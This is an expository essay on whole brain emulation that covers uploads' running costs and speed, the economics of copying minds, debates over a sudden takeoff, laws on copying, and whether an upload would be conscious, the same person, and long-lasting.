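| Speed-up | Outside time for one experienced year |
|---|---|
| 1/120 (slowest Fudan result) | 120 years |
| 1/65 (fastest Fudan result) | 65 years |
| 1 | 1 year |
| 5 (top of the 2026 estimate) | 73 days |
| 260 (Hanson's 7-millimetre body) | 1.4 days |
| 1 million (physical ceiling) | 32 seconds |

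*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the price of running an emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 per hour of outside time, which is the rent on the chips at $2 each per hour. At 5 times real time, an experienced year would last 73 days, or 1,752 hours. It would cost about $70 million at the central price of $40,000 an hour, with a range of $35 million to $140 million. Each experienced hour would cost about $8,000, which is 40 times the paper's figure of $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work. If the price of computing halved every two years, an experienced hour would cost $200 after about eleven years.

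The number of chips needed depends on memory, so on this estimate the emulation would cost the same to run for a day at any speed up to the maximum. An experienced year at real time would cost about $350 million. Hanson, by contrast, expects cost to rise in proportion to speed. If the rent is fixed, each hour of thought is cheapest at the chips' maximum speed. That is about five times real time, 200 times slower than the thousandfold speed-up in many arguments about whether a fast mind would count as superintelligent.

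### Waiting for the outside world

Much of the work that drives economic growth involves waiting for physical processes, and a faster mind does not speed those up. For example, uploads that designed faster chips to run on would have to wait about three months for a factory to make them from blank silicon, which would feel like 65 years at 260 times real time. According to the LessWrong post, neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, which would also delay research on better emulations.

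Thorstad's slow steps would hold up uploads too. If waiting takes up a fraction w of a project's time, and thinking becomes s times faster, the project goes 1/(w + (1 − w)/s) times faster. If half the time is waiting, an upload running at 5 times real time would finish the project 1.7 times faster than a person, and one running at 260 times real time would almost reach the limit of twice as fast. A modest speed-up brings most of the possible benefit for this kind of work, so there would be little reason to pay for more.

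Faster researchers could reduce the waiting somewhat by planning each experiment more carefully, running many at once, and replacing some with computer simulations where the underlying science is well understood. An operator could also pause the researchers until the results came in, so they would not experience the wait. But an experiment that depends on the result of another would still have to wait for it.

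Contact with ordinary people would feel slow too. To an upload running at 260 times real time, a sentence that takes five seconds to say would seem to last more than 20 minutes. A message from London to New York and back takes about 70 milliseconds, which would feel like 18 seconds. Hanson expected the Earth to feel bigger to fast uploads because of such delays, and interest rates to seem lower because a year's return would take so long to arrive.

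Speed would help most with work that is nearly all thinking, such as mathematics, where a single upload running at 5 times real time could do five years' work in one. The benefit is less clear for programming because programmers have to run and test what they write. An upload running at 260 times real time would wait what felt like 11 days for a program that takes an hour to run.

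## What copying minds would do to research, wages and growth

Speeding up one researcher helps little if each result takes months to arrive, but a thousand researchers can wait for different results at the same time. Copying could therefore raise growth even if uploads never ran much faster than people, and it would also change the working lives of both uploads and humans. Hanson described most of these effects in his 1994 essay, assuming nobody had yet built AI that could do the same jobs more cheaply.

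### One contract lawyer, copied

Hanson asks readers to imagine an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, job and paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which would depend on whether its wages could cover some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy had to repay a lender for its hardware out of its wages, since it might still be glad to exist.

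Suppose clients pay $200,000 for a year of contract drafting, and running an uploaded lawyer costs $40,000 a year for hardware, power and minimum comforts. Each copy leaves $160,000 for itself and its lender, so making another is profitable. The price of drafting falls as more copies compete, and copying stays profitable until a year of drafting sells for about $40,000. Human lawyers who can't live on that have to leave the trade, although more contract lawyers are working than before. Hanson expected a large fraction of them to be copies of one person.

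Even if most uploads refuse to be copied or hold out for a comfortable salary, wages fall to the least that any capable upload will accept, which could be far below what the typical upload wants. This takes only a small group of willing uploads, as long as the group is too large for its members to agree to keep wages up.

Uploads would take longer to replace humans in some trades. Copies of one person would think alike, which would be a handicap in creative work. Clients might like this in a contract lawyer, though, because every copy would share the same reputation. If no upload had the right training, a lender could pay to train one and recover the cost by selling its copies' labour, much as software companies recover development costs. Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers because early uploads would lack good bodies.

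Clients who save $160,000 on each year of drafting can spend it on more contracts or on something else, and the owners of computers, land and power stations earn more from supplying the uploads. This is why Hanson expected total wealth to rise while pay per worker fell. People who lived on wages and owned nothing would lose badly, while people with a spread of investments could stop working and keep getting richer. He suggested that people sell a fraction of their future wages in advance and buy shares in mutual funds, but few people today could find a buyer for those wages. Sandberg noted that human incomes would rise only if people kept their share of the world's capital.

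Copying would also change which kinds of people existed. The makeup of human populations changes slowly even when family sizes differ greatly. The Hutterites, an American religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a tiny minority. An upload who liked being copied could outnumber everyone else as fast as factories supplied the hardware. Hanson expected this to favour capable people who valued life even when it was hard and short. Lenders would speed up the process by seeking out such people, who would be the most likely to repay. When a copy ran out of money, its lender would take back the hardware. Some people would call that dying, while others might compare it to forgetting a party because they were too drunk. The second group would take more risks and leave more copies, so attitudes to death would change as well. But uploads who copied themselves recklessly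 would lose out in the long run, because selection would favour lineages that earned the best return on their copies.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) roughly estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs, and engineers had found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities. The 1,000 most productive families of copies would earn most of the wages. Yet the share of world income going to wages would rise, because there would be so many workers. In Nordhaus's model, labour's share instead falls towards zero, but much of the difference comes from how uploads are classified. Hanson counts an upload as a worker, while Nordhaus's categories would make it information capital.

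### Why output would grow faster

Factories can build machines much faster than a population can raise new workers. If a country doubles its machines but not its workforce, each person has more machines to look after and each new machine adds less. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it is a major reason why investment alone can't keep growth high. Copying minds would remove this effect, because factories could make workers too. Hanson, writing in Angle Journal (2015), expected abundant labour to raise the returns to capital.

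If factories can make everything that production needs, the economy grows at a rate of s/p a year, where p is the number of years an upload and its tools take to earn back their cost and s is the share of those earnings that owners reinvest. It then doubles about every 0.69 × p/s years. If p is one year and owners reinvest everything, it doubles in a little over eight months. Doubling every month with full reinvestment would require uploads and tools that earned back their cost in about six weeks.

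In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that the economy would double every few weeks, based partly on past growth modes and partly on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in goods. He thought the speed of uploads would add little to growth. In a later essay, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the economy to double "every few months or faster". His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses deliberately cautious assumptions, and growth in its model rises from 4.3 per cent a year to about 40 per cent, roughly the rate at which computers improve. An economy that doubles every three weeks grows more than 100,000-fold in a year, while one growing at 40 per cent a year takes about two years to double. The ability to copy minds is a good reason to expect faster growth, but how much faster is uncertain.

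Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, rejected all of these figures. He wrote on Econlib in 2016 that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month, because there were too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks, but he gave no specific example. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked which part of the infrastructure couldn't be doubled in a year, however much technology advanced.

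Chip production may well keep the economy from doubling every month. Chips take about three months to make, so each batch would have to earn eight times its cost as soon as it arrived. A yearly doubling would be much easier, since a batch would only have to earn about 20 per cent more than its cost. But uploads would also need new chip factories, which take years to build.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue, much as Thorstad does about slow steps, that whatever is essential and hard to improve will hold growth back. If thinking made up two-thirds of the cost of everything and became free, the same money would buy three times as much, but growth would then return to whatever rate the remaining third allowed. Uploads could overcome only part of this limit by operating robots.

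### Solomonoff's race to infinity

Copies could also do research, including research on cheaper computers, which would make further copies cheaper. Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, turned this loop into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was writing about intelligent machines, but the model fits any mind that is expensive to train once and cheap to copy afterwards. Sandberg gives it in this form:

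C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

C is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and copies, and it starts at 1. C′ is the amount it grows each year. R is yearly spending on copies, measured so that R = 1 would buy a second community of the original size each year at starting prices. A is the rate at which researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that the original community takes four years to double the computing power a dollar buys, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

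The equation combines two assumptions. If x is the computing power that a dollar buys, the community grows by R times x each year, and x has a growth rate of A times C. A community twice the size therefore improves computers twice as fast. At the start C² − 1 is zero, so only the spending adds researchers. Later the squared term dominates, and doubling the community makes it grow four times as fast. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

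Integrating 1/C′ from C = 1 to infinity gives the time this takes. The times that Solomonoff published and Sandberg repeated are slightly too long.

| Spending, R | Years to infinity, as printed | Years to infinity, recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Cutting the budget by 99% makes the model reach infinity only about 17 years later, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

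Like Sandberg, Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and he claimed only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold. In the version with R = 0.1, the community is 46 times its original size three months before the infinity, when computers are doubling in value for money every month. It reaches 100 times its original size about six weeks before the infinity. All the growth in those last three months has to happen in less time than a factory now takes to make one batch of chips.

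The growing difficulty of research delays the infinity in Solomonoff's equations but doesn't remove it. The 18-fold rise in chip researchers that Thorstad cites, spread over some 21 doublings, means that each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more researchers than the last. Adding this to the equations moves the infinity from 11.0 years to about 14.6 when R is 0.1. The infinity would disappear only if each doubling in value for money took at least twice as many researchers as the one before. So in this model the limits that matter most are physical ones, such as production times, energy and the smallest possible size of a transistor. However, the model's assumption that research needs only researchers is generous.

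The loop would also be much harder to start with uploads, because it can't begin until emulations cost no more than the people they replace. Solomonoff guessed that by 2025 the hardware for one human-level mind would cost about $10,000. On the 2026 LessWrong estimate of emulation costs, one emulation would cost that much to rent for 15 minutes. Replacing the work of 10,000 computer scientists, at 2,000 hours a year each, would cost $160 billion a year, compared with $4 billion for people paid $200 an hour.

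### Shulman and Hanson on a sudden takeoff

If the gap does close, events might follow a scenario Hanson described in a November 2008 blog post, in which rival companies race to build the first affordable emulation. He expected them to cut costs quickly by simplifying their software, perhaps by several factors of ten, after which further savings would be hard to find. The leading project would probably be no more than a year ahead. It would start selling emulations as soon as they undercut the wages of some profession, and the world economy would settle into a new and faster growth rate, as it had after the arrival of farming and industry.

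Carl Shulman replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the first profession to become cheaper to emulate than to hire might be the project's own engineers. The project could then expand its research team by renting computers. It could copy its best people, run the copies fast while they learned unfamiliar subjects, and then copy the trained versions. Shulman wrote the rate of research as s′ = h × e(s), where s is the total research done so far in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as research accumulates.

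If doubling the research done always doubles e, progress is exponential, and ten times the hardware makes it ten times faster. If e rises more than that, progress speeds up without limit, and if it rises less, progress slows in percentage terms. Shulman thought a steady doubling would need a coincidence. He argued that a government that seized the project and gave it a large fraction of the country's server farms could run "many millions" of copies at once and set off an intelligence explosion.

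"Many millions" looks too high for the moment when emulations first become competitive. If an emulated engineer costs $200 an hour, a trillion dollars a year, roughly what the United States spends on defence, buys five billion hours, the work of about 570,000 copies running round the clock or 2.5 million people working full time. Even so, if 1,000 engineers had taken ten years to build the first emulation, that team could put in the same number of hours in a day and a half. No government could hire that many good emulation engineers at any price, which is the best reason to take Shulman seriously.

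The same number of research hours wouldn't necessarily produce the same progress, however. Anyone who simplifies an emulation has to check that the emulated person stays sane, and that person has to live through the observation period. If each round of changes required a month of experienced time, and the emulation ran at five times normal speed, thirty consecutive rounds would take six months. The project could test many changes at once, but every test subject would use hardware that a researcher could otherwise have used.

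Hanson's main objections were economic. He argued that using an emulation for research costs its owner the market wage it could have earned elsewhere. Another commenter, the economist James Miller, pointed out that a rival expected to succeed could borrow money to catch up. Shulman answered that selling emulations would risk giving away the design, so the leader would do better to keep them and improve them in secret. He also expected governments to step in before ordinary competition got going.

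Much of their disagreement is therefore about secrecy. Hanson thought early farmers and industrialists had gained only modest leads because information leaks between human projects. Shulman replied that companies and armies had often kept secrets for months, and that a few months might be enough. If Hanson was right, uploading would bring a very fast boom spread across many companies and countries, whereas on Shulman's view one government might be in charge by the end of it.

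### Uploads that improve themselves

Yudkowsky raised a different objection in the comments on Hanson's post. He thought a world of emulated people would be "just more of the same but faster", rather than an intelligence explosion or a point beyond which prediction fails. But he thought that anyone who could make upload software a thousand times more efficient without driving the uploads insane could also upgrade them.

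Simplifying an emulation is different from making it smarter, because an engineer can compare the simplified version with the original person and undo any change that makes them differ. Nobody has a model of the smarter version to copy. Hanson replied that his efficiency gains would come from removing unnecessary detail from the first emulations, which would not require much understanding of how the brain works.

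The most direct way around this lack of understanding is trial and error. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposed teaching thousands or millions of copies of one person in different ways, then using the best performers to start the next round. Experimenters could also change the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. He expected most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more able. Researchers could delete the failures and reuse the hardware. Each generation of this selective breeding might last weeks.

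Choosing the best-taught copy would find the best way to teach that person, but it couldn't take them beyond what their brain is able to learn. Only changes to the brain itself could do that, and Chalmers's doubt about whether emulation is an extendible method applies to those changes. Trial and error might provide a way to keep improving the brain, or it might find a few useful changes and then stall, as drug companies often do.

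Testing altered copies would also be expensive, because they would have to do research to show whether they had become better at it. At the LessWrong estimate of $70 million for an experienced year, a trial of 1,000 altered copies for one year each would cost $70 billion and take 73 days. If computing became 40 times cheaper, so that emulations cost the same as well-paid professionals, the trial would cost $1.75 billion, which a large company could afford. Ten trials in a row would still take two years. Shorter trials would save time but favour minds that were good at short tests.

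Shulman also suggested a way to raise output without creating a new kind of mind. A company could save an upload's state when it was rested and alert, copy that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply output several times. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that it would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever the deleted copies had learned would be lost. The practice would raise output once, with no continuing effect on growth.

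In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied to Shulman's paper that copies doing different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A company that kept returning to a single best copy would lose much of that learning, and the copy that was best on average might be worse at every job than a specialist. He also doubted that engineers could make people much more loyal to a group without making them somewhat less mentally agile, since evolution had already shaped human teamwork for a long time.

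Even if altering minds proved too hard, emulated researchers could work on AI instead, as Chalmers suggested. Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point" partly for this reason in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. AI research may be the more likely way for uploads to start an intelligence explosion, because the researchers could design a mind without having to alter a human one.

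### Laws on copying

All these forecasts assume that the law lets people copy minds freely. Hanson expected strong opposition, since voters already disliked competition from foreign workers, and he thought governments might ban uploading or restrict copying. He recommended taxing copies instead and giving the money to people who lost their wages.

A law that guaranteed uploads an income could slow economic growth. Suppose an upload and its tools cost $50,000, use $20,000 of power a year and earn $100,000 a year. They pay for themselves in seven and a half months, and with full reinvestment the upload economy doubles about every five months. If the law guaranteed each upload $60,000 a year to spend on itself, they would take two and a half years to pay for themselves, and the doubling time would rise to 21 months. Giving uploads the same protection as human workers would therefore slow growth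 but let the uploads live better.

Hanson's argument requires only a few people willing to be copied, so consent is less of an obstacle than it seems. He also proposed that copies agree to the terms of their lives before they are made, including that they will end when they can no longer pay for their hardware. But the original is the one who agrees. The copy will remember agreeing but may feel differently once it faces deletion. Courts could refuse to enforce such agreements, as they refuse to enforce slavery contracts, and most of the savings from short-lived copies would then disappear. Shulman's breeding experiments would be even harder to defend, because the damaged copies would be people if uploads are conscious.

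How long such laws lasted might depend on how fast economies grew. Shulman argued that a country which allowed unrestricted copying could quickly become richer and stronger than all the others, which would then abandon their rules or lose influence. At one doubling a month, the permissive country would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, too fast for more cautious countries to ignore. At 40 per cent a year it would take a decade to grow 29-fold, which would leave time to negotiate a treaty. The argument that regulation would fail therefore depends on growth being extremely fast.

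### If copies cost more than people

These effects don't begin until a copy costs less than the person it replaces. In Hanson's model, machines at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. They make human workers more productive, wages rise as computers improve, and growth continues at its ordinary rate. Wages start to fall only when machines become cheap enough to take over most jobs.

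Emulations would have an especially narrow range of early jobs because they do what people do. At the estimated $8,000 per experienced hour, spending $100 billion a year on them would buy 12.5 million hours, the work of about 6,000 full-time researchers. The world already has around nine million, so the addition would barely affect total research or measured growth.

A few buyers might still pay $8,000 for an hour with a copy of the best living specialist if the alternative was no specialist at all. Some people would also pay for speed. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses one such plan, to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster so that their work can keep up with progress in AI. People paying for speed would care more about meeting a deadline than about how the cost compares with wages.

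If computing prices halved every two years, emulations that cost as much to run as a professional paid $200 an hour would take almost nine years to become as cheap as a worker paid $10 an hour. Highly paid people would therefore face competition first, and growth would rise over most of a decade as copies spread into lower-paid work.

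## Whether uploading would end death

For uploading to save someone from death, the upload must meet three conditions, and it could meet any one of them while failing the others. It must be conscious, since a machine that held the person's memories but felt nothing would give them no further life. It must be the same person, not just a convincing successor. And it must keep running, or at least stay recoverable, for longer than the body would have lasted.

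### Whether an upload would be conscious

Asking an upload whether it is conscious would not settle the question, since it would claim to be, just as the original person did. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on biology expect this claim to be false. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, so they expect a good enough emulation to be conscious.

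Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, which reprints part of his 2010 paper, sides with the functionalists. He concedes that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that nobody knows how neurons could be either. In his main argument, he imagines replacing a brain piece by piece. A tiny device learns what one neuron does, takes over its job and sends the same signals to its neighbours. More devices do the same until no neurons remain. Each device behaves exactly like the neuron it replaced, so the person acts normally throughout and keeps saying they are conscious.

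If consciousness disappeared during this process, it would do so either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, when one device took over, engineers could divide that replacement into ten smaller ones and look again. Repeating this would eventually make consciousness depend on a single neuron or part of one, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, the person might, halfway through, see only in black and white while still naming colours correctly and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a mind working normally could be so wrong about itself. He concludes that consciousness would stay, and that it is an "organisational invariant", a property that depends only on a system's pattern of cause and effect. Being a computer is such a property, so a simulated computer really computes, but wetness is not, so a simulated rainstorm is dry.

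*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, brings together the best objections. One, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that Chalmers's argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, it would change as the tissue was replaced, and the person might not notice. People can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can still see. But those patients also walk into furniture, while Chalmers's half-replaced person would behave just as before.

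Seth's other objection is that exact replacements may be impossible. Neurons signal partly through nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of points. Some of a neuron's electrical spikes also seem to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging molecules, so part of its signalling serves a biological need that a chip doesn't have. If the replacements behaved even slightly differently, the person's behaviour could change along with their experience, and Chalmers's puzzle would not arise.

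This objection seems stronger against chips in a living brain than against a complete emulation, which could simulate the gas along with the cells. Seth doubts that even a simulation could cover enough locations, but that depends partly on computing power. His objection does show that Chalmers's argument applies only to exact functional duplicates. The cheapest emulations in the 2026 LessWrong estimate leave out the weakest synapses, and nobody knows whether the argument would still apply to them.

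Block thinks that consciousness may require the biological machinery beneath the brain's computations, as he argues in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (summarised in SelfAwarePatterns' 2025 blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*). Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, reply that such claims come in a testable and an untestable form. In the untestable form, a machine could process information exactly as the brain does and still lack consciousness because of its material. No experiment could support this, because a patient with a chip in place of part of the brain would give the same reports as before. Researchers have already made a blind patient see simple images by stimulating electrodes in the visual cortex, and their only evidence that it worked was the patient's report.

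The testable form of the view is that living tissue processes information in ways that machines cannot, and that consciousness needs that processing. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that this could be true but find little evidence of any feature that is both unique to living things and necessary for consciousness. Johannes Kleiner similarly argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to life.

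Klatzmann and Doerig acknowledge that untestable claims can still be true. That may not trouble a scientist much, but it matters a great deal to someone about to let a machine slice up their brain. If the biological theorists were right, the upload would report a complete success even though it was not conscious.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* that only living bodies that maintain themselves can have experiences. If so, an upload running on a machine would have none, and switching off a machine that begs for its life would do it no harm. Their case rests on the view that experience is more fundamental than matter and that life is its necessary physical sign. Few functionalists would accept that view, so the paper mostly shifts the disagreement to whether it is true.

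A position between the two camps may matter more in practice. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories, describes a proposal by Milinkovic and Aru that consciousness may require a biological style of computing. The brain mixes continuous and discrete signals, its large-scale activity can't be separated from its small-scale activity, and its energy use shapes both. Other materials might reproduce this style, so the same uploaded person might be conscious on specially built hardware but not on ordinary GPUs. The proposal also conflicts with scale separation, the assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom's whole plan depends on.

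Expert opinion gives some support to the hope that an upload would be conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a draft book, cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI by 2100. People who expect consciousness in machines quite unlike a brain have even more reason to expect it in a close working copy of one. The replacement argument makes it more likely than not that a very faithful upload would be conscious, but it doesn't justify much confidence.

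### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him.

He then imagines a scan that leaves the brain of a man called Dave intact. BioDave wakes in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave presumably keeps the house and the friends, and it is natural to say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, destroying BioDave's body could hardly turn DigiDave into Dave. So a scan that destroys the brain seems to kill the person and leave a copy.

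The argument seems stronger from BioDave's perspective. Suppose the clinic had meant to destroy him but the equipment failed, and a technician now comes to kill him. BioDave would have good reason to object, and hearing that DigiDave was doing well would be little comfort.

One reply is the "closest-continuer" theory, which holds that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave no longer existed. The theory allows a person to survive an upload that destroys the original, but it makes a person's identity depend on what happens to somebody else's body.

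Chalmers thinks that optimists have a better reply, which he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If surgeons moved the two halves of a brain into two bodies and both halves went on working, the resulting people couldn't both be identical to the original, because they wouldn't be identical to each other. Yet the original would seem to have survived, in the way that matters, in both of them. Michael Cerullo developed a similar view for uploading, called "branching identity", which *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) mentions briefly. On this view, both branches continue the person who was scanned, but they become different people as soon as they separate, and ending either one is a death.

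Branching handles the bedside case well. The technician would be killing someone, whereas a scan that destroyed the brain before it woke would end no separate life. The drawback is that a few minutes of waking experience would decide whether destroying the same brain was a killing. On this view, a harmless scan would give Dave a future in the computer, but BioDave would still grow old and die.

| What survival requires | Scan destroys the brain | Scan leaves the brain intact | Gradual replacement |
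|---|---|---|---|
| The same living brain or body | Death | The original survives and the upload is someone else | Death, perhaps with no clear moment |
| Being the closest continuer | Survival | The original survives and the upload is someone else | Survival |
| Psychological continuity, with branching allowed | Survival | The person continues as both | Survival |

The optimists' best argument is gradual replacement. Suppose doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work identically. No single month's work seems likely to turn him into somebody else, and if none does, the fully artificial Dave after 100 months is still Dave. An opponent could say that one of the replacements kills him, or that he survives a little less each month, but either answer would raise the same worry about ordinary life, in which neurons die and the brain's matter changes over the years.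 Doctors might then do the work in hours, minutes or seconds, and there is no obvious speed at which it would become fatal. At the limit, they would replace the whole brain at once.

Pessimists can reply that preserving identity depends on the intermediate stages. Most people would say that a ship whose planks are replaced one by one is still the same ship, but that a replica in another dock is a new one. Chalmers thinks this is the pessimists' best reply. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He also leans towards thinking that they would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one.

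Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement offers no such advantage. They assume that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. They then compare each with an imaginary procedure in which devices learn each neuron's function and all take over at once.

Instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance, because scan-and-copy puts the new brain farther from the old one. But replacing neurons in place also moves each neuron's function, by 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres. Over 86 billion neurons, these moves add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. Wiley and Koene see no reason why identity should survive them but not a move of a few metres across an operating room.

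Instant and gradual replacement differ only in speed, and even gradual replacement would have to be quick. Finishing in 100 days would require replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Any cutoff speed for survival would seem arbitrary. If faster procedures instead preserved less of the person, two identical brains could contain different proportions of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene conclude that slow replacement, instant replacement and scan-and-copy must either all preserve the person or all fail to.

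Wiley and Koene's point about distance is convincing. Their assumption that identical results must have the same identity is more doubtful, because history often determines what a thing is. A perfect copy of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery. They could answer that forgery, unlike survival, is a matter of law and custom. Even so, their argument shows only that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does, so a cautious reader could accept it and decide to avoid gradual replacement as well.

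Gradual replacement would still have a practical advantage, which Wiley and Koene deliberately leave out of their comparison. Real devices would be imperfect, and a patient who noticed something wrong after the first 2 per cent could ask the doctors to stop, whereas a patient could not back out of a destructive scan partway through.

Both arguments assume that accurate copying is possible. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) treats this as an open scientific question. Quantum physics forbids exactly copying an unknown quantum state, and nobody knows whether anything important about a person depends on such states. If something does, Dave and an accurate copy of him could never exist at the same time. But Aaronson is sceptical of his own proposal, and an emulation only needs to match the brain to within the brain's own noise.

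The rest of the body may matter too. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether an emulation could keep its identity and memories in a generic simulated body, since a person's skills are adapted to their own body. Others reply that long-term memory and personality are in the brain, that the body mainly affects passing states such as mood, and that the emulated brain could adapt to a new body. They seem right about identity, since people remain themselves after amputations and organ transplants, but an early upload might have to learn to walk again.

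Philosophers disagree about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers reports, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards death. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, reported in Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), that found 40 per cent for death and 35 per cent for survival.

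People who work on preserving the dead are more hopeful. Biostasis means preserving a person after legal death, by cold or chemical fixation, in case a future technology can revive them. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people who worked in the field to complete a questionnaire, and 22 did. The questionnaire asked whether an emulation, done as well as possible, would revive them and continue their experience. Thirteen (59 per cent) mostly or fully expected it would, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected it would not.

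The sample was small and came mainly from conference speakers and their contacts, who are likely to be optimistic. Respondents who didn't want biostasis for themselves answered on behalf of someone who had signed up. Given the group's likely optimism, the most striking result is that almost a quarter leaned against counting emulation as revival, although on average the group gave it a 62 per cent chance of eventually being technically able to revive people preserved by 2025.

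One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would enthusiastically claim to have survived. Chalmers expects most people to accept gradual uploading as survival once their friends have gone through it and seem unchanged. Public opinion would therefore probably come to favour uploading whether or not anyone survived it.

### How long an upload would last

Hanson wrote in 1994 that backups would allow "near immortality for those who could afford it". If an accident destroyed an upload's hardware, someone could load the latest backup into a new machine, and the upload would lose only the time since that backup. This helps only if a person's identity can survive copying. Someone who thinks a destructive scan is fatal should also think that an upload dies when its hardware is destroyed, even if a backup is restored.

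Storing a mind would be far cheaper than running it. The synapse data in the LessWrong estimate fill about 3.5 petabytes. Disks to hold them would cost $70,000 at $20 a terabyte, which is less than the cost of running the mind for two hours at the estimate's central price of $40,000 an hour.

Backups reduce the risk of death but don't remove it. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) point out that anyone with a fixed risk of dying each year will almost certainly die eventually. With a 1 per cent annual risk, a single copy has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If the owner keeps three copies with independent risks and replaces any losses every year, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9 per cent. But over a million years, all three would probably be lost in the same year at some point.

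Sandberg and Armstrong show that an upload has a real chance of surviving forever only if the number of its copies keeps growing, though it need grow only as fast as the logarithm of time. If each copy has a yearly risk µ of being lost, the chance of losing all N copies in one year is µ^N. If N is c × ln t in year t, that chance is 1/t^k, where k = c × ln(1/µ). When k is greater than 1, these yearly chances add up to a finite total, however long the future is. For example, with a 1 per cent yearly risk for each copy, an upload could start with two copies and add one after 10 years, another after 100, another after 1,000 and so on. The chance of ever losing them all would be about 1 in 900.

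It is hard to keep the risks to the copies independent. A war, a faulty update or a new law could destroy every copy at once, and a bankrupt storage company might stop paying for the disks. If the risk of losing every copy at once were 1 in 1,000 a year, even an upload with a million copies would have only about a 50% chance of lasting 700 years.

Extra copies also create a danger that biological people don't face. Hanson warned that pirates who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves, and that the torture would leave no direct physical evidence. McKenzie and colleagues note that people who believe the upload would really be them might be more alarmed by the prospect of running on an operating system controlled by someone hostile. Death limits how long a biological person can be held captive, but an upload might not have that limit.

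Hanson suggests that some uploads would see deletion as no worse than forgetting a party, which is most plausible for short-lived copies. If an upload makes a copy in the morning and deletes it at night, the original survives and lacks only the copy's memories of that day. Kenneth Hayworth, who proposed a detailed method for emulating preserved brains, thinks that personal identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a copy may sometimes be acceptable if the memories persist elsewhere. Cerullo would call the deletion a death, however recent the copy. The party comparison becomes less convincing the longer the copy lives, because a copy that had spent thirty years raising a family would lose far more than the memory of an evening.

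If an upload couldn't afford to keep running, its owner might pause it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) acknowledges that pausing raises questions about continuity, but denies that this counts against the simulation being conscious. Pausing resembles a coma without ageing, and might be a sensible way to wait for lower prices. If computing costs halved every two years, a year at normal speed that costs $350 million today would cost about $330 after forty years. But a paused mind experiences nothing and depends on somebody else to restart it.

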